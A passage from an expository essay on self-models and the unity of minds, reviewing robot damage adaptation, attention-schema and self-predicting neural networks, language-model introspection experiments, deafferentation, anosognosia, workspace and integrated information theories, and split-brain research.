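In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robotic wrist that estimates the forces on it from how far it has bent. Cutting or melting part of the wrist changes how it bends, which makes the estimates wrong. The wrist's flexible parts are lattices, and the researchers listed 54 places where they might be cut or burned. Allowing up to three injuries at once gives 26,290 possible conditions. One neural network compresses any of these conditions into three numbers, and a second uses those numbers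 to predict the forces.

After an injury, the program takes a sample of very different conditions from the 26,290 possible ones and calculates the forces each would imply. It then finds the weighted mixture of these predictions that best fits a few seconds of measurements, which the robot can collect by lifting an object of known weight. The program does this without determining which condition the wrist is in. The method reduced the prediction error by 90%. If that figure refers to the squared error on which the network was trained, the typical error fell to about a third of its earlier size.

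Avtges and colleagues also explain why they did not use a method like Cully's. Searching directly for behaviour that works can be excellent for a well-defined task, but it gives the robot no model of its own mechanics. A wrist that had only found a good way to trace one outline still could not estimate how hard it was pressing.

### Networks that model their own attention

A system can model more than its body. According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed to explain awareness, the brain also has a simplified model of its own attention. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares this attention schema, which may help to control attention, to the brain's model of the arm, which helps to control the arm.

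In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether an artificial agent benefits from a model of its own attention, called an attention schema. The agent had to catch a falling ball with a paddle. Visual noise obscured the ball except inside a small window of attention, which the agent also had to move. The schema tracked the window's position. With it, the agent learned to follow and catch the ball. When the researchers disabled the schema after training, performance fell sharply.

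That drop is not very informative, since any network will do badly without an input it has learned to rely on. Removing the schema before training was a better test. In theory, the agent could still have worked out the window's position from what it saw, but Wilterson and Graziano found that it was worse at learning the task.

In a later version of the task, training could use part of the agent's capacity for anything. The harder it was to tell where the agent's attention was, the more of this capacity went to tracking it. This fits the earlier example of the robot that can read its battery gauge when a job arrives.

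Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, studied cooperation between agents. In one game, a team of agents tries to keep away from ghosts, and in another, two agents clean a maze together. They compared five arrangements. One had an attention mechanism alone, and the other four combined it with a second network in different ways. In the arrangement based on Graziano's theory, the second network predicted the result of the agent's attention and could switch off parts of it.

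The attention schema did best in both games, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. A later paper from Graziano's group cites the results as showing a great improvement. One variant, which passed the predicted attention straight to the part of the agent that chose its actions, did about as well as the version closest to the theory, so it isn't clear whether the advantage came from controlling attention.

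Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks that model their own attention are better at judging other networks' attention. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, then recorded each network's attention and scrambled half of the recordings. A second network had to learn to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, where guessing would be right half the time.

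| | Judge without a schema | Judge with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Judged network with a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

Giving the judge a schema added about ten percentage points in one case and less than two in the other. Giving one to the network it was judging added 18 or 26 points. A schema therefore mainly made a network easier to read, and improved its ability to read others much less.

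The larger effect may have a more mundane explanation. In networks with a schema, attention was recorded after the schema had set some of its values to zero. Scrambling a pattern with many zeros might leave more obvious traces, whether or not the network had learned to predict itself. A network that zeroed attention values in the same way but was not trained to predict itself would have been a useful comparison. Farrell and colleagues do rule out a general advantage from the added machinery, at least for pictures, because the schema did not significantly change how well the networks sorted them.

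In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. Both networks chose their pixels at the same time and lost reward if they chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. Pairs with two schemas earned about 16% more than pairs with none, although they overlapped only about 6% less.

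In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner gradually learned to colour many. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the schema made the network more predictable. That seems plausible, but it is also easier to avoid interfering with a partner that colours so few pixels.

### Networks that predict their own activity

A network might become easier to read because learning to predict itself changes it. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this by giving ordinary classifiers a second job. Besides recognising a digit, for example, the network had to predict the activity of some of its own internal units. Training minimised

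$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the error on the main task, $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two jobs.

The second term shrinks if the network gets better at predicting its activity or if that activity becomes easier to predict. Similarly, someone who wants to know what she will have for breakfast next Tuesday can study her habits or start eating porridge every day.

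Training seems to have made considerable use of the second way. The researchers measured how widely the connection strengths in the final layer varied, and estimated a quantity that roughly reflects how many parameters a network effectively uses. Adding self-modelling lowered both measures in networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews. This moved the networks closer to the case in the earlier counting argument where a small part can represent the whole.

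The benefits are less clear than the title suggests. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, and it improved a little only for the film reviews. With too much weight on self-prediction, the two smallest kinds of digit network largely failed to learn their main task. The two tasks can conflict because a network whose internal units never changed would predict itself perfectly but could not recognise anything.

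Premakumar and colleagues compared self-modelling networks only with networks that had no second task. Many extra tasks make networks simpler, and so do standard methods that penalise large connection strengths. Training a network to predict the activity of a different, fixed network would help to show whether any of the effect depends on a network predicting itself. Graziano co-wrote three of these four studies of artificial networks, so further tests by other groups would be valuable.

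All these networks had a self-model because researchers provided one or trained for it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic looked for self-knowledge that nobody had directly trained. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a language model, added that pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, naming the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings and almost never reporting an injection when there was none. They sometimes reported the injection before the concept had affected anything they had written, so they can't have inferred it from their own text. Ely Hahami and colleagues found the same 20% in a much smaller Llama model, but its performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question. It was better at classifying how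 strong the injection was, with up to 70% accuracy where guessing would give 25%. Victor Godet found that in another small model, injections also made "yes" a more likely answer to unrelated questions. Lindsey had checked for this effect in Claude and did not find it, so it may explain some of the smaller models' successes but not Claude's. These experiments test whether a model can report a change in its own state when asked, and they don't show that it uses the information for anything else.

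### A man who lost the sense of his own position

People normally know where their limbs are without looking, through a sense called proprioception. In 1971 an illness destroyed both this sense and the sense of touch below the neck in Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher. The nerves that carry commands to his muscles were intact, so he wasn't paralysed, and he could still feel pain and temperature. But he couldn't control his movements, and his arms might drift without his knowledge when he wasn't watching them.

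Waterman taught himself to move again by looking at his body and planning each movement. It took him well over a year to learn to walk. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole studied him for many years and describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) how much concentration this requires. If the lights go out while Waterman is standing, he is likely to fall.

He had never lost his general knowledge of his body. He knew how many legs he had and how they bent, and he could decide where to put them. He lacked up-to-date information about where they were, which makes him almost the reverse of the six-legged robots, which had measurements of how they were moving but an outdated model of their legs. His recovery shows that sight can supply this information instead. He still needs it, since he usually loses control of his body when he can't see it.

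Gesture is an exception. Cole and his colleagues Shaun Gallagher and David McNeill filmed Waterman telling a story with his hands hidden from his view. He still gestured in time with his speech, and his gestures had recognisable shapes, although he placed his hands less accurately relative to each other. Unlike reaching for a cup, gesturing doesn't require the hand to end at an exact point.

Waterman's success is also unusual. Another patient, known as G.L., has a similar but more extensive loss and uses a wheelchair. Two people are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from the extent of the damage and how much from things like age, training and determination.

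### Patients who do not know that they are paralysed

Waterman knew what was wrong with him, but some people who become paralysed on one side, usually the left, after a stroke insist that they can move normally. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. A patient asked to clap may wave her right hand in the air and say that she has clapped. The condition often fades within days or weeks but can last much longer.

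Some patients know they are paralysed, while others with the same paralysis are unaware of it, a condition called anosognosia. Knowing about the paralysis doesn't restore movement, but it affects what patients attempt. In experiments by the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, patients could choose between a one-handed task and a better-rewarded task that needs two hands, such as tying a shoelace. Patients with anosognosia usually chose the two-handed task, failed, and later chose it again. They are also at risk of falls, since they may try to walk if they think both legs work.

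The comparison is imperfect because strokes that cause anosognosia are often large, and many of the patients also fail to notice things on their left. But many can talk sensibly about other subjects and may admit to other health problems, so a general failure of reasoning isn't enough to explain what they say about the arm.

One leading explanation of anosognosia is that the brain predicts the result of a movement whenever it issues a command, and that patients mistake the prediction for the movement. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) tested this with a realistic rubber hand, placed where it looked like the patient's own paralysed left hand. Sometimes they asked the patient to raise the hand, and sometimes they said someone else would raise it. When the hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to report that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves.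 Patients who knew they were paralysed did not make this mistake. The result fits the explanation well, although there were only four patients in each group.

T-Resilience also keeps using a model of the robot's body as it was before the damage. The model remains useful because the program compares its predictions with what the robot actually does and learns which ones are unreliable. In anosognosia, the prediction seems to persist while this comparison fails or has too little influence.

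Correct information sometimes gets through by another route, as it did for Waterman. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported on a woman who had persistently denied her paralysis until they showed her a video of herself. She immediately acknowledged it and did not deny it again. She had already been able to see the arm from her bed, so seeing it from outside, after she had stopped trying to move it, apparently made the difference.

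Anthony Marcel and colleagues (2004) found something similar when they asked patients how well they could do various two-handed tasks, and then how well the questioner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Some patients who overestimated their own abilities gave more realistic answers about the questioner. They seem to have had relevant information about their paralysis without applying it to themselves.

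Patients' actions can also contradict what they say about their paralysis. Gianna Cocchini and colleagues (2010) gave patients everyday tasks that people normally do with both hands. Some patients who denied their paralysis still approached the tasks in a way that suited someone with one good hand. Others said they were paralysed but acted as if they weren't. It is therefore hard to regard a person's self-model as a single description that she either has or lacks. Information about the arm can reach the processes that control action without reaching those that control speech, or the other way round.

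### When a self-model is worth having

Walking forward quickly is a single task with an immediate measure of success, so a robot can recover by trying one gait after another. An arm that may have to reach any point around any obstacle can't practise every case in advance, and neither can a stroke patient who has to decide whether to carry a tray, get out of bed or drive. For both, one fact about the body affects many future choices, much as Wentworth's theorem requires. A self-model is also more useful when mistakes cause damage, since a simulated robot can fall over a thousand times without breaking anything.

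At the other extreme, self-modelling made no consistent difference to accuracy in sorting pictures. This is unsurprising, because whether a photograph shows a golf ball doesn't depend on the state of the network that classifies it. Cooperation is a more promising use, because an agent's partner benefits from being able to predict what the agent will do, but the evidence comes from small networks playing simple games.

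In every case where a self-model clearly helped, it covered only what the task required, such as the shape of an arm or the position of a window of attention. The vehicle with swapped wires could work with even less. It could reverse its steering whenever the light had been getting dimmer for several seconds. It would sometimes do so for the wrong reason, such as someone turning down the lamp, but it would soon switch back. The setting of that switch would usually match the wiring, so one could call it a self-model with two possible states, even though nothing in the vehicle would need to represent the vehicle as a whole.

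## How the parts of one brain are integrated

Some stroke patients deny that an arm is paralysed but still approach everyday tasks as if they could use only one hand. Information about the arm has reached one part of the brain but not another. Spreading it to every part might not be enough to make the patient fully self-aware, because all the parts of a system could have the same information without belonging to one mind.

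Suppose a guitar made of smart bricks has finished classifying itself. Someone then cuts the connections in its neck and stops the bricks from updating. Every brick still shows the colour for "guitar", so both ends have the same correct information about the whole object. But what happens at one end can no longer affect the other.

An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024) describes patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Activity in the visual areas on the two sides still seemed to rise and fall together when the patients' eyes were open, but not when they were closed. Perhaps the two halves were only responding to the same room, without communicating at all.

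### What two units lose when they are separated

A simple example has two units, $A$ and $B$, that can each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely at the start. Under one rule, each unit copies the other at every step, so they swap values. Under a second rule, each unit keeps its own value. Under a third, both units copy the result of a fresh coin toss outside the system.

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. In terms of the entropy $H$ from the good regulator theorem, it is

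$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

When units $A$ and $B$ copy each other, the pair's present state has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does its next state. The joint entropy of the two states is also only 2 bits, because the present state determines the next. The pair's present state therefore carries $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$ bits of information about its next state. For $A$ alone, the same calculation gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, because its next value depends entirely on $B$.

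| Rule | Bits the pair carries about its next state | Bits $A$ carries about its own | Bits $B$ carries about its own | Bits lost by separating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both copy the same coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two systems are equally predictable as wholes, but only the first loses any predictability when we consider its units separately. The third resembles the two visual areas. At any moment you can infer $B$'s value from $A$'s, so the units share one bit of mutual information, but neither affects the other.

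This is ordinary mutual information, not the measure that integrated information theory uses. Subtracting the parts from the whole can also give a negative loss, because it counts information the parts share more than once. For example, if two units that each copy their own state always start with the same value, the pair carries 1 bit about its future and so does each unit. The loss is then 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

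Few people would say that two units swapping a pair of bits have a mind. So a theory that explains a mind's unity by integration has to specify which kind of integration matters, or how much is needed. The two best-known theories differ on this.

### Broadcasting to many parts

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed it into a theory about neurons. Specialised processes do much of the brain's work in parallel, without the person noticing. According to the theory, these processes compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. When one of them wins, the workspace broadcasts its information to many of the others, and workspace theorists hold that this broadcast makes the information conscious.

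Suppose a woman is reading on a train when a loudspeaker announces her station. Some processes in her brain are recognising printed words, others are keeping her upright, and others are analysing sounds. If the station's name enters the workspace, processes for planning, speech, movement and memory can all use it. She can put her book away, tell her friend they have arrived, and remember the announcement the next day. If the name doesn't enter the workspace, her brain may still process the sound, but she will probably miss her stop.

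Supporters of the theory expect a sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity across distant brain areas, which they call ignition, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. In a 2001 experiment, Dehaene and colleagues flashed words for 29 milliseconds. When other shapes came immediately before and after a word, people did not see the word, but it still activated areas involved in reading, and people responded faster to the same word afterwards. When people could see the word, the activity was much stronger and spread to parietal and prefrontal areas.

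de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe another experiment, by Bekinschtein and colleagues, which used sequences of tones. A low tone after three high ones produced a characteristic brain signal even in people with reduced consciousness. But if that sequence had come several times, so that a fourth high tone was now the surprise, only fully conscious people showed the signal. Detecting this surprise requires keeping track of a longer pattern, which is the sort of job for which the theory says a workspace is needed.

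These results fit the theory well, though some of the extra activity may come from people thinking about and reporting the words they see. Even if the theory is right, the contents of the workspace need not be about the system itself. They could be the name of a station, for example. If the content were "my left arm doesn't move", many parts of the brain could use it, and the theory could describe the stroke patients as people in whom this information fails to reach the workspace. We would still need to find out why it fails.

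### Cause and effect within a system

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience instead of from what brains do. Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023. Besides existing, they say, every experience has five properties:

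- It exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality).
- It is this specific experience and no other (information).
- It is a unity, which we cannot divide into separate experiences (integration).
- It has definite borders, containing some things and leaving others out (exclusion).
- It has structure, such as a face to the left of a window (composition).

The theory then looks for a physical system with matching properties, and understands them as properties of cause and effect. The system must make a difference to itself, in a specific way, as a whole, and so on. To measure integration, one cuts the system in imagination and replaces the signals that used to cross the cut with random noise. Let $s$ be the present state of the system and $s'$ the next state that $s$ specifies most strongly. For a cut $\theta$, the integrated information about the effect is

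$$\varphi_e(\theta) = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p_\theta(s' \mid s)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability after the cut. (A negative result counts as zero.) A similar formula, $\varphi_c$, applies to the system's past, and the smaller of the two is the value for that cut.

The next step is to find the minimum partition, the cut that makes the least difference relative to the most that a cut of that kind could make. The value at that cut is the system integrated information, $\varphi_s$. Using the weakest point makes sense because a chain with one broken link is in two pieces, however strong the other links are.

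If the two units that copy each other are at 1 and 0, they will next be at 0 and 1 with certainty. Cutting the connection from $A$ to $B$ makes $B$'s next value random, so the probability of that state falls to one half and $\varphi_e$ for this cut is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If each unit copies itself, cutting between them changes nothing, so $\varphi_e$ is zero. It is also zero if $A$ affects $B$ but $B$ doesn't affect $A$, because the cut can be made from $B$ to $A$, which changes nothing.

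Candidate systems can overlap, as a hemisphere does with the whole brain. The theory counts only the candidate with the highest $\varphi_s$ and excludes every other one that overlaps with it. If this rule is applied to group minds, the members of a conscious group would have no separate consciousness. The theory then identifies what each subset of units in the selected system specifies about causes and effects, and how these specifications overlap. The specifications and their overlaps form a cause-effect structure, and their integrated information adds up to $\Phi$, the amount of consciousness. According to the theory, an experience is identical to this structure.

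Nobody can calculate these quantities for a brain because there are too many ways to divide it. Even 10 units can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and 100 units in about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. In 2013, Casali and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to people's brains and measured how complex the response was. The response was more complex when people were awake than in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, as the theory would predict, though other theories could explain this too.

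*Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, warns that the calculation only helps researchers estimate something about a system's experience, and that the theory does not regard consciousness as an algorithm. The theory instead ties consciousness to the physical system's causes and effects. For a limited period, a larger network without feedback can produce the same responses as a network with feedback, but its $\varphi_s$ will be zero. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig and colleagues concluded that no experiment based on what subjects do or report could confirm that this difference matters. A defender can reply that we know our own experience directly and can apply what we learn from it to other systems, but we still need reports to check whether it holds for anyone else.

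Neither theory requires the parts to know the whole. In workspace theory, the shared information can be about anything. In integrated information theory, the parts must affect one another in ways that any division of the system would disrupt, but no part has to represent the system.

### The grid and the blank wall

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that integrated information theory assigns consciousness to the wrong things. Because the theory's measure depends on how hard a system is to divide, an engineer can raise it without making the system do anything clever. One of his examples was a network of simple logic gates whose connections are so mixed that any even split breaks many of them. The network might only check data for errors, but with enough gates it would have more integrated information than a human brain, so the theory implies that it would be more conscious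 than a person.

Tononi replied by accepting an even more extreme case, that a flat grid of simple gates could be conscious if it were large enough. He asked Aaronson to consider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. Hardly anything happens, but the experience of an extended surface has a lot of structure, since every spot is next to others and inside larger regions. Parts of the visual cortex are arranged rather like a grid, and Tononi thinks this explains why space feels extended. He considers the intuition that a grid can't be conscious no more reliable than other intuitions that science has overturned.

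Aaronson answered that we have to test a theory of consciousness against the cases we are most confident about, for example that people are conscious and simple error-checkers are not. If we let the theory override our judgments about those cases, it is hard to see what could count against it.

Aaronson seems to have the stronger argument. Intuitions about grids could be wrong, but the theory's axioms also rest on what seems obvious to someone reflecting on her own experience, and the step from the axioms to the formula is much less obvious than the axioms themselves. The blank wall example doesn't help much either, because the person looking at the wall has a whole brain, so her experience doesn't show that a grid would experience anything on its own. Aaronson was writing about earlier versions of the measure, and the numbers would be different now, but Tononi's answer didn't depend on them.

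### Testing the theories against each other

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report an experiment that supporters of both theories helped design. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, also included researchers who favoured neither theory, and only they collected and analysed the data. Everyone agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure.

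The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forwards. They had to respond to a few targets, such as one particular face. In each block of trials, two of the four categories were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study what happens when people simply see something. They used magnetic resonance imaging with 120 participants and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

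| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mainly at the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category in both, orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Some lasting activity at the back, and no second burst in front |
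| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | The prefrontal cortex with areas for faces or objects, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and brief links to the front on only some measures |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst. The theory predicts that the workspace will update when an image disappears, because the person's experience changes. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. The equipment was sensitive enough to detect responses, since 99 of those electrodes responded when images of any category appeared, and electrodes in visual areas responded when images vanished. Prefrontal activity also allowed a computer to tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, but it contained almost no information about which way a face was turned, which participants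 presumably also saw.

The main failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. According to the theory, the network of connections specifies the experience, so the connections should stay active as long as the experience does. Poor electrode coverage could explain the result, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The results on duration fit the theory better, because some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

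Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the successes at the back of the brain and the sparse coverage. Workspace theorists objected that participants could see every image clearly, so the experiment never compared seeing with not seeing, and lasting activity at the back might occur without awareness. Ferrante and colleagues replied that they were looking for failures, and that failures are harder to excuse when the images are easy to see. Their reply answers the objection as it applies to the missing burst, but it doesn't make the activity at the back positive evidence for integrated information theory, because many rival theories would predict that activity too.

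In 2023, soon after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. That charge is hard to defend, because the theory produced a testable prediction that turned out to be wrong. But the failed predictions were about where and when brain activity would occur, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise those details and keep the core idea. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether broadcasting or irreducible causation unifies a mind.

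Newer publications have not settled the matter. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Recordings from single neurons, which the human study lacked, should give a more detailed picture. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* gives other researchers access to part of the Cogitate data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the 2025 results undermine both theories' central predictions and are more informative about the measurements than about the theories.

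### Brains cut in two

Researchers can study integration more directly by seeing what happens when the connections are gone. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibres, connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and people who have had the operation are called split-brain patients. Each hemisphere receives information mainly from the opposite half of the visual field and the opposite hand, which it also controls. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

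In the experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, patients often said they had seen nothing when an object appeared on the left, but picked it out with their left hand. A patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. Sperry concluded that such patients have "two separate conscious entities or minds" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

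In another experiment, Joe saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire with a dog on top of it. Each hemisphere had understood its own word, but the drawing didn't combine them into a hot dog. This looks much like the second rule for the two units, because each hemisphere carried its own information and no information existed only in the pair.

Split-brain patients can also have the same self-knowledge in both hemispheres. According to de Haan and colleagues, each disconnected hemisphere can recognise the patient's own face in a photograph. Both hemispheres therefore have some information about the whole person, but this has not been enough for the patient to compare an object on the left with one on the right.

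Outside the laboratory, though, these patients usually behave like one person and report feeling the same as before. They also fail fewer tests than the textbook description suggests. They can say whether two line segments on opposite sides would join up, and they can see a dot appear to jump from one side to the other. Every patient researchers have tested can detect a stimulus anywhere and indicate its location with either hand or in words. When early patients said they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they couldn't identify the stimulus.

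In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut, as confirmed by scans. The patients couldn't compare images shown on opposite sides of their visual field. But they could report a stimulus anywhere in view, and they judged its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was also true when they were confident in their answers, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

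In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offer other explanations. Some connections deeper in the brain survive the operation, and either hemisphere may be able to control either hand for simple pointing. The hemispheres could also cue each other, for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face. One patient, L.B., could name a number from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

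Three bits are enough to distinguish eight possible numbers, so even a very crude signal could convey which one it was. Volz and colleagues therefore expect location, which is easy to encode, to cross between the hemispheres more readily than identity. They say this happened in one of Pinto's experiments, although Pinto and colleagues report in their summary that patients recognized identity above chance with every kind of response. Pinto's group found no significant difference in reaction times when patients pointed with the "wrong" hand, which counts against slow cueing. But they did not report reaction times for several experiments with spoken answers, where one hemisphere's control of both hands can't explain the results.

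Volz and colleagues think split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which these patients searched for a target roughly twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while other people were no faster. In another, patients could remember two separate sequences of patterns, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. Both results are good evidence that the hemispheres work independently, but many unconscious processes in a healthy brain also work independently and in parallel. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could do so much without being conscious. That is plausible, but Pinto and colleagues could accept that the right hemisphere's perceptions are conscious and still say that they belong to the same person.

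A more recent study from Pinto's side of the debate, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that a patient's brain no longer automatically combined information from the two halves of his visual field, though he could still combine it deliberately. The study presents this as further evidence for a unified mind with divided unconscious processing. But deliberate comparison also leaves more time for cueing, so the opposing view can explain the result too.

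In their review, de Haan and colleagues, including Pinto and Volz, conclude that there isn't enough evidence to decide. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining something, and using a brain scan to read each hemisphere's choice. If the two choices were unrelated, it would be hard to argue that the patient had a single decision-maker. Agreement would be less informative than they imply, because the hemispheres share a past and could have the same habits. If both tended to pick the third option, they would often agree without communicating, like the two units that always started with the same value.

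### One centimetre of fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut with one man, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. All four had their operations in Germany. B.T.'s surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

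In one test, the researchers touched a patient's finger where the patient couldn't see it. The patient had to show which finger or spot the researchers had touched, using either the same hand or the other one.

| Patient | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|
| B.T. (1 cm left) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| N.R. (complete cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| T.J. (complete cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
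| L.J. (complete cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Guessing would be right 20 to 25% of the time. B.T. also had no trouble naming things he saw on the left or held in his left hand. The researchers had expected him to succeed only with vision, because the surviving fibres normally connect visual areas. T.J., by contrast, insisted that she felt nothing when holding an object in her left hand, although she could use that hand to locate touches on it perfectly.

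The contrast between B.T. and T.J. is striking, but some of the other results are weaker. Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if performance across the hemispheres was not significantly better than chance, a threshold a patient could easily miss with very few trials. N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand, which is much better than guessing but did not reach significance. He was also about equally good with either hand at copying patterns with coloured blocks and at following spoken instructions to make gestures.

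The study still weakens the idea that deeper connections kept Pinto's patients unified. Those connections were intact in all four German patients, but only B.T. performed normally throughout. Volz and Gazzaniga co-wrote the study, so a replication by someone on the other side of the debate would be useful.

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a companion study of brain activity by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, found that patients with some remaining fibres kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres. Only complete cuts disrupted it broadly. The researchers think B.T.'s brain rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres in the roughly six years after his operation. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had selective problems when tested within a few months of surgery, which fits this explanation. But their remnants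 may have been smaller, and nobody followed B.T. from the start to observe the change. Animal experiments in the 1960s had already suggested that a one-centimetre strand at the back could be enough for combining perceptions.

Part of B.T.'s success may be less surprising than it sounds. Identifying one of five fingers takes about 2.3 bits, which a small fraction of 250 million fibres can easily carry. The tests show that the information needed for everyday unity can pass through a narrow channel, much as a coarse self-model can be enough for control, but they don't show that this channel still carries everything the full bundle did.

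### What the theories say about split brains

Both theories seem to imply that a complete cut produces two conscious subjects. In workspace theory, each hemisphere has its own prefrontal areas and could broadcast to its own processes, although de Haan and colleagues note that the theory has not been very explicit about this. In Tononi's model in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the connections between two "hemispheres" replaces one large integrated system with two smaller ones. A third, much less integrated system contains both hemispheres and a shared source of input from below. The current version of Tononi's theory would exclude this third system because it overlaps with the other two.

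Under the exclusion rule, cutting a few more fibres between the hemispheres can turn one subject into two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hemisphere on its own would have a $\varphi_s$ of 10, while the whole brain has 12. As a surgeon cuts fibres, the value for the whole brain falls to 11, then 10.1, then 9.9. At 10.1 there is still one subject, but at 9.9 there are two. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Christof Koch presents partial and complete split-brain patients as evidence for a prediction that follows from exclusion.

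B.T.'s normal performance is consistent with that prediction but only weakly supports it. Nobody can calculate whether a centimetre of fibres puts his brain above or below the threshold, so the opposite result could have fit the theory too. Behaviour can also have thresholds for ordinary reasons. A town with ten bridges may have no traffic jams until the last bridge closes, but the jams wouldn't show that the town had become two towns.

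According to a third theory, recurrent processing theory, a unified mind does not need this kind of integration. When people track several moving objects, each hemisphere follows the ones on the opposite side largely independently, but the person experiences them all. If unintegrated information can belong to one mind in an intact brain, the same might be true in a split brain. However, people with intact brains can usually compare what they see on the left with what they see on the right, so their two streams of information are less separate than those of split-brain patients.

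Some philosophers also question whether a split-brain patient must have a whole number of minds. The two hemispheres might share some experiences, such as a mood, but not others. If so, the question of whether the patient has one mind or two would have no exact answer, and the uncertain evidence would be less puzzling.

### Communicating models and a language model's workspace

In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes to study the same questions in computers by building a simple artificial world, similar to the Game of Life, containing many small neural networks. Each network would observe and predict part of that world and exchange imperfect messages with the others. Fitz suggests that this communication would produce a shared model that comes to represent the collective itself, and that consciousness arises from the communication rather than from modelling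 alone.

Fitz's research programme has no results so far. Fitz supports it partly with the good regulator theorem, which does not establish that a regulator needs a model of itself. An experiment would need a control group of networks that observe the same world but cannot communicate. Without this control, the models of the communicating networks might agree only because the networks observed the same world, like the visual areas of the disconnected hemispheres.

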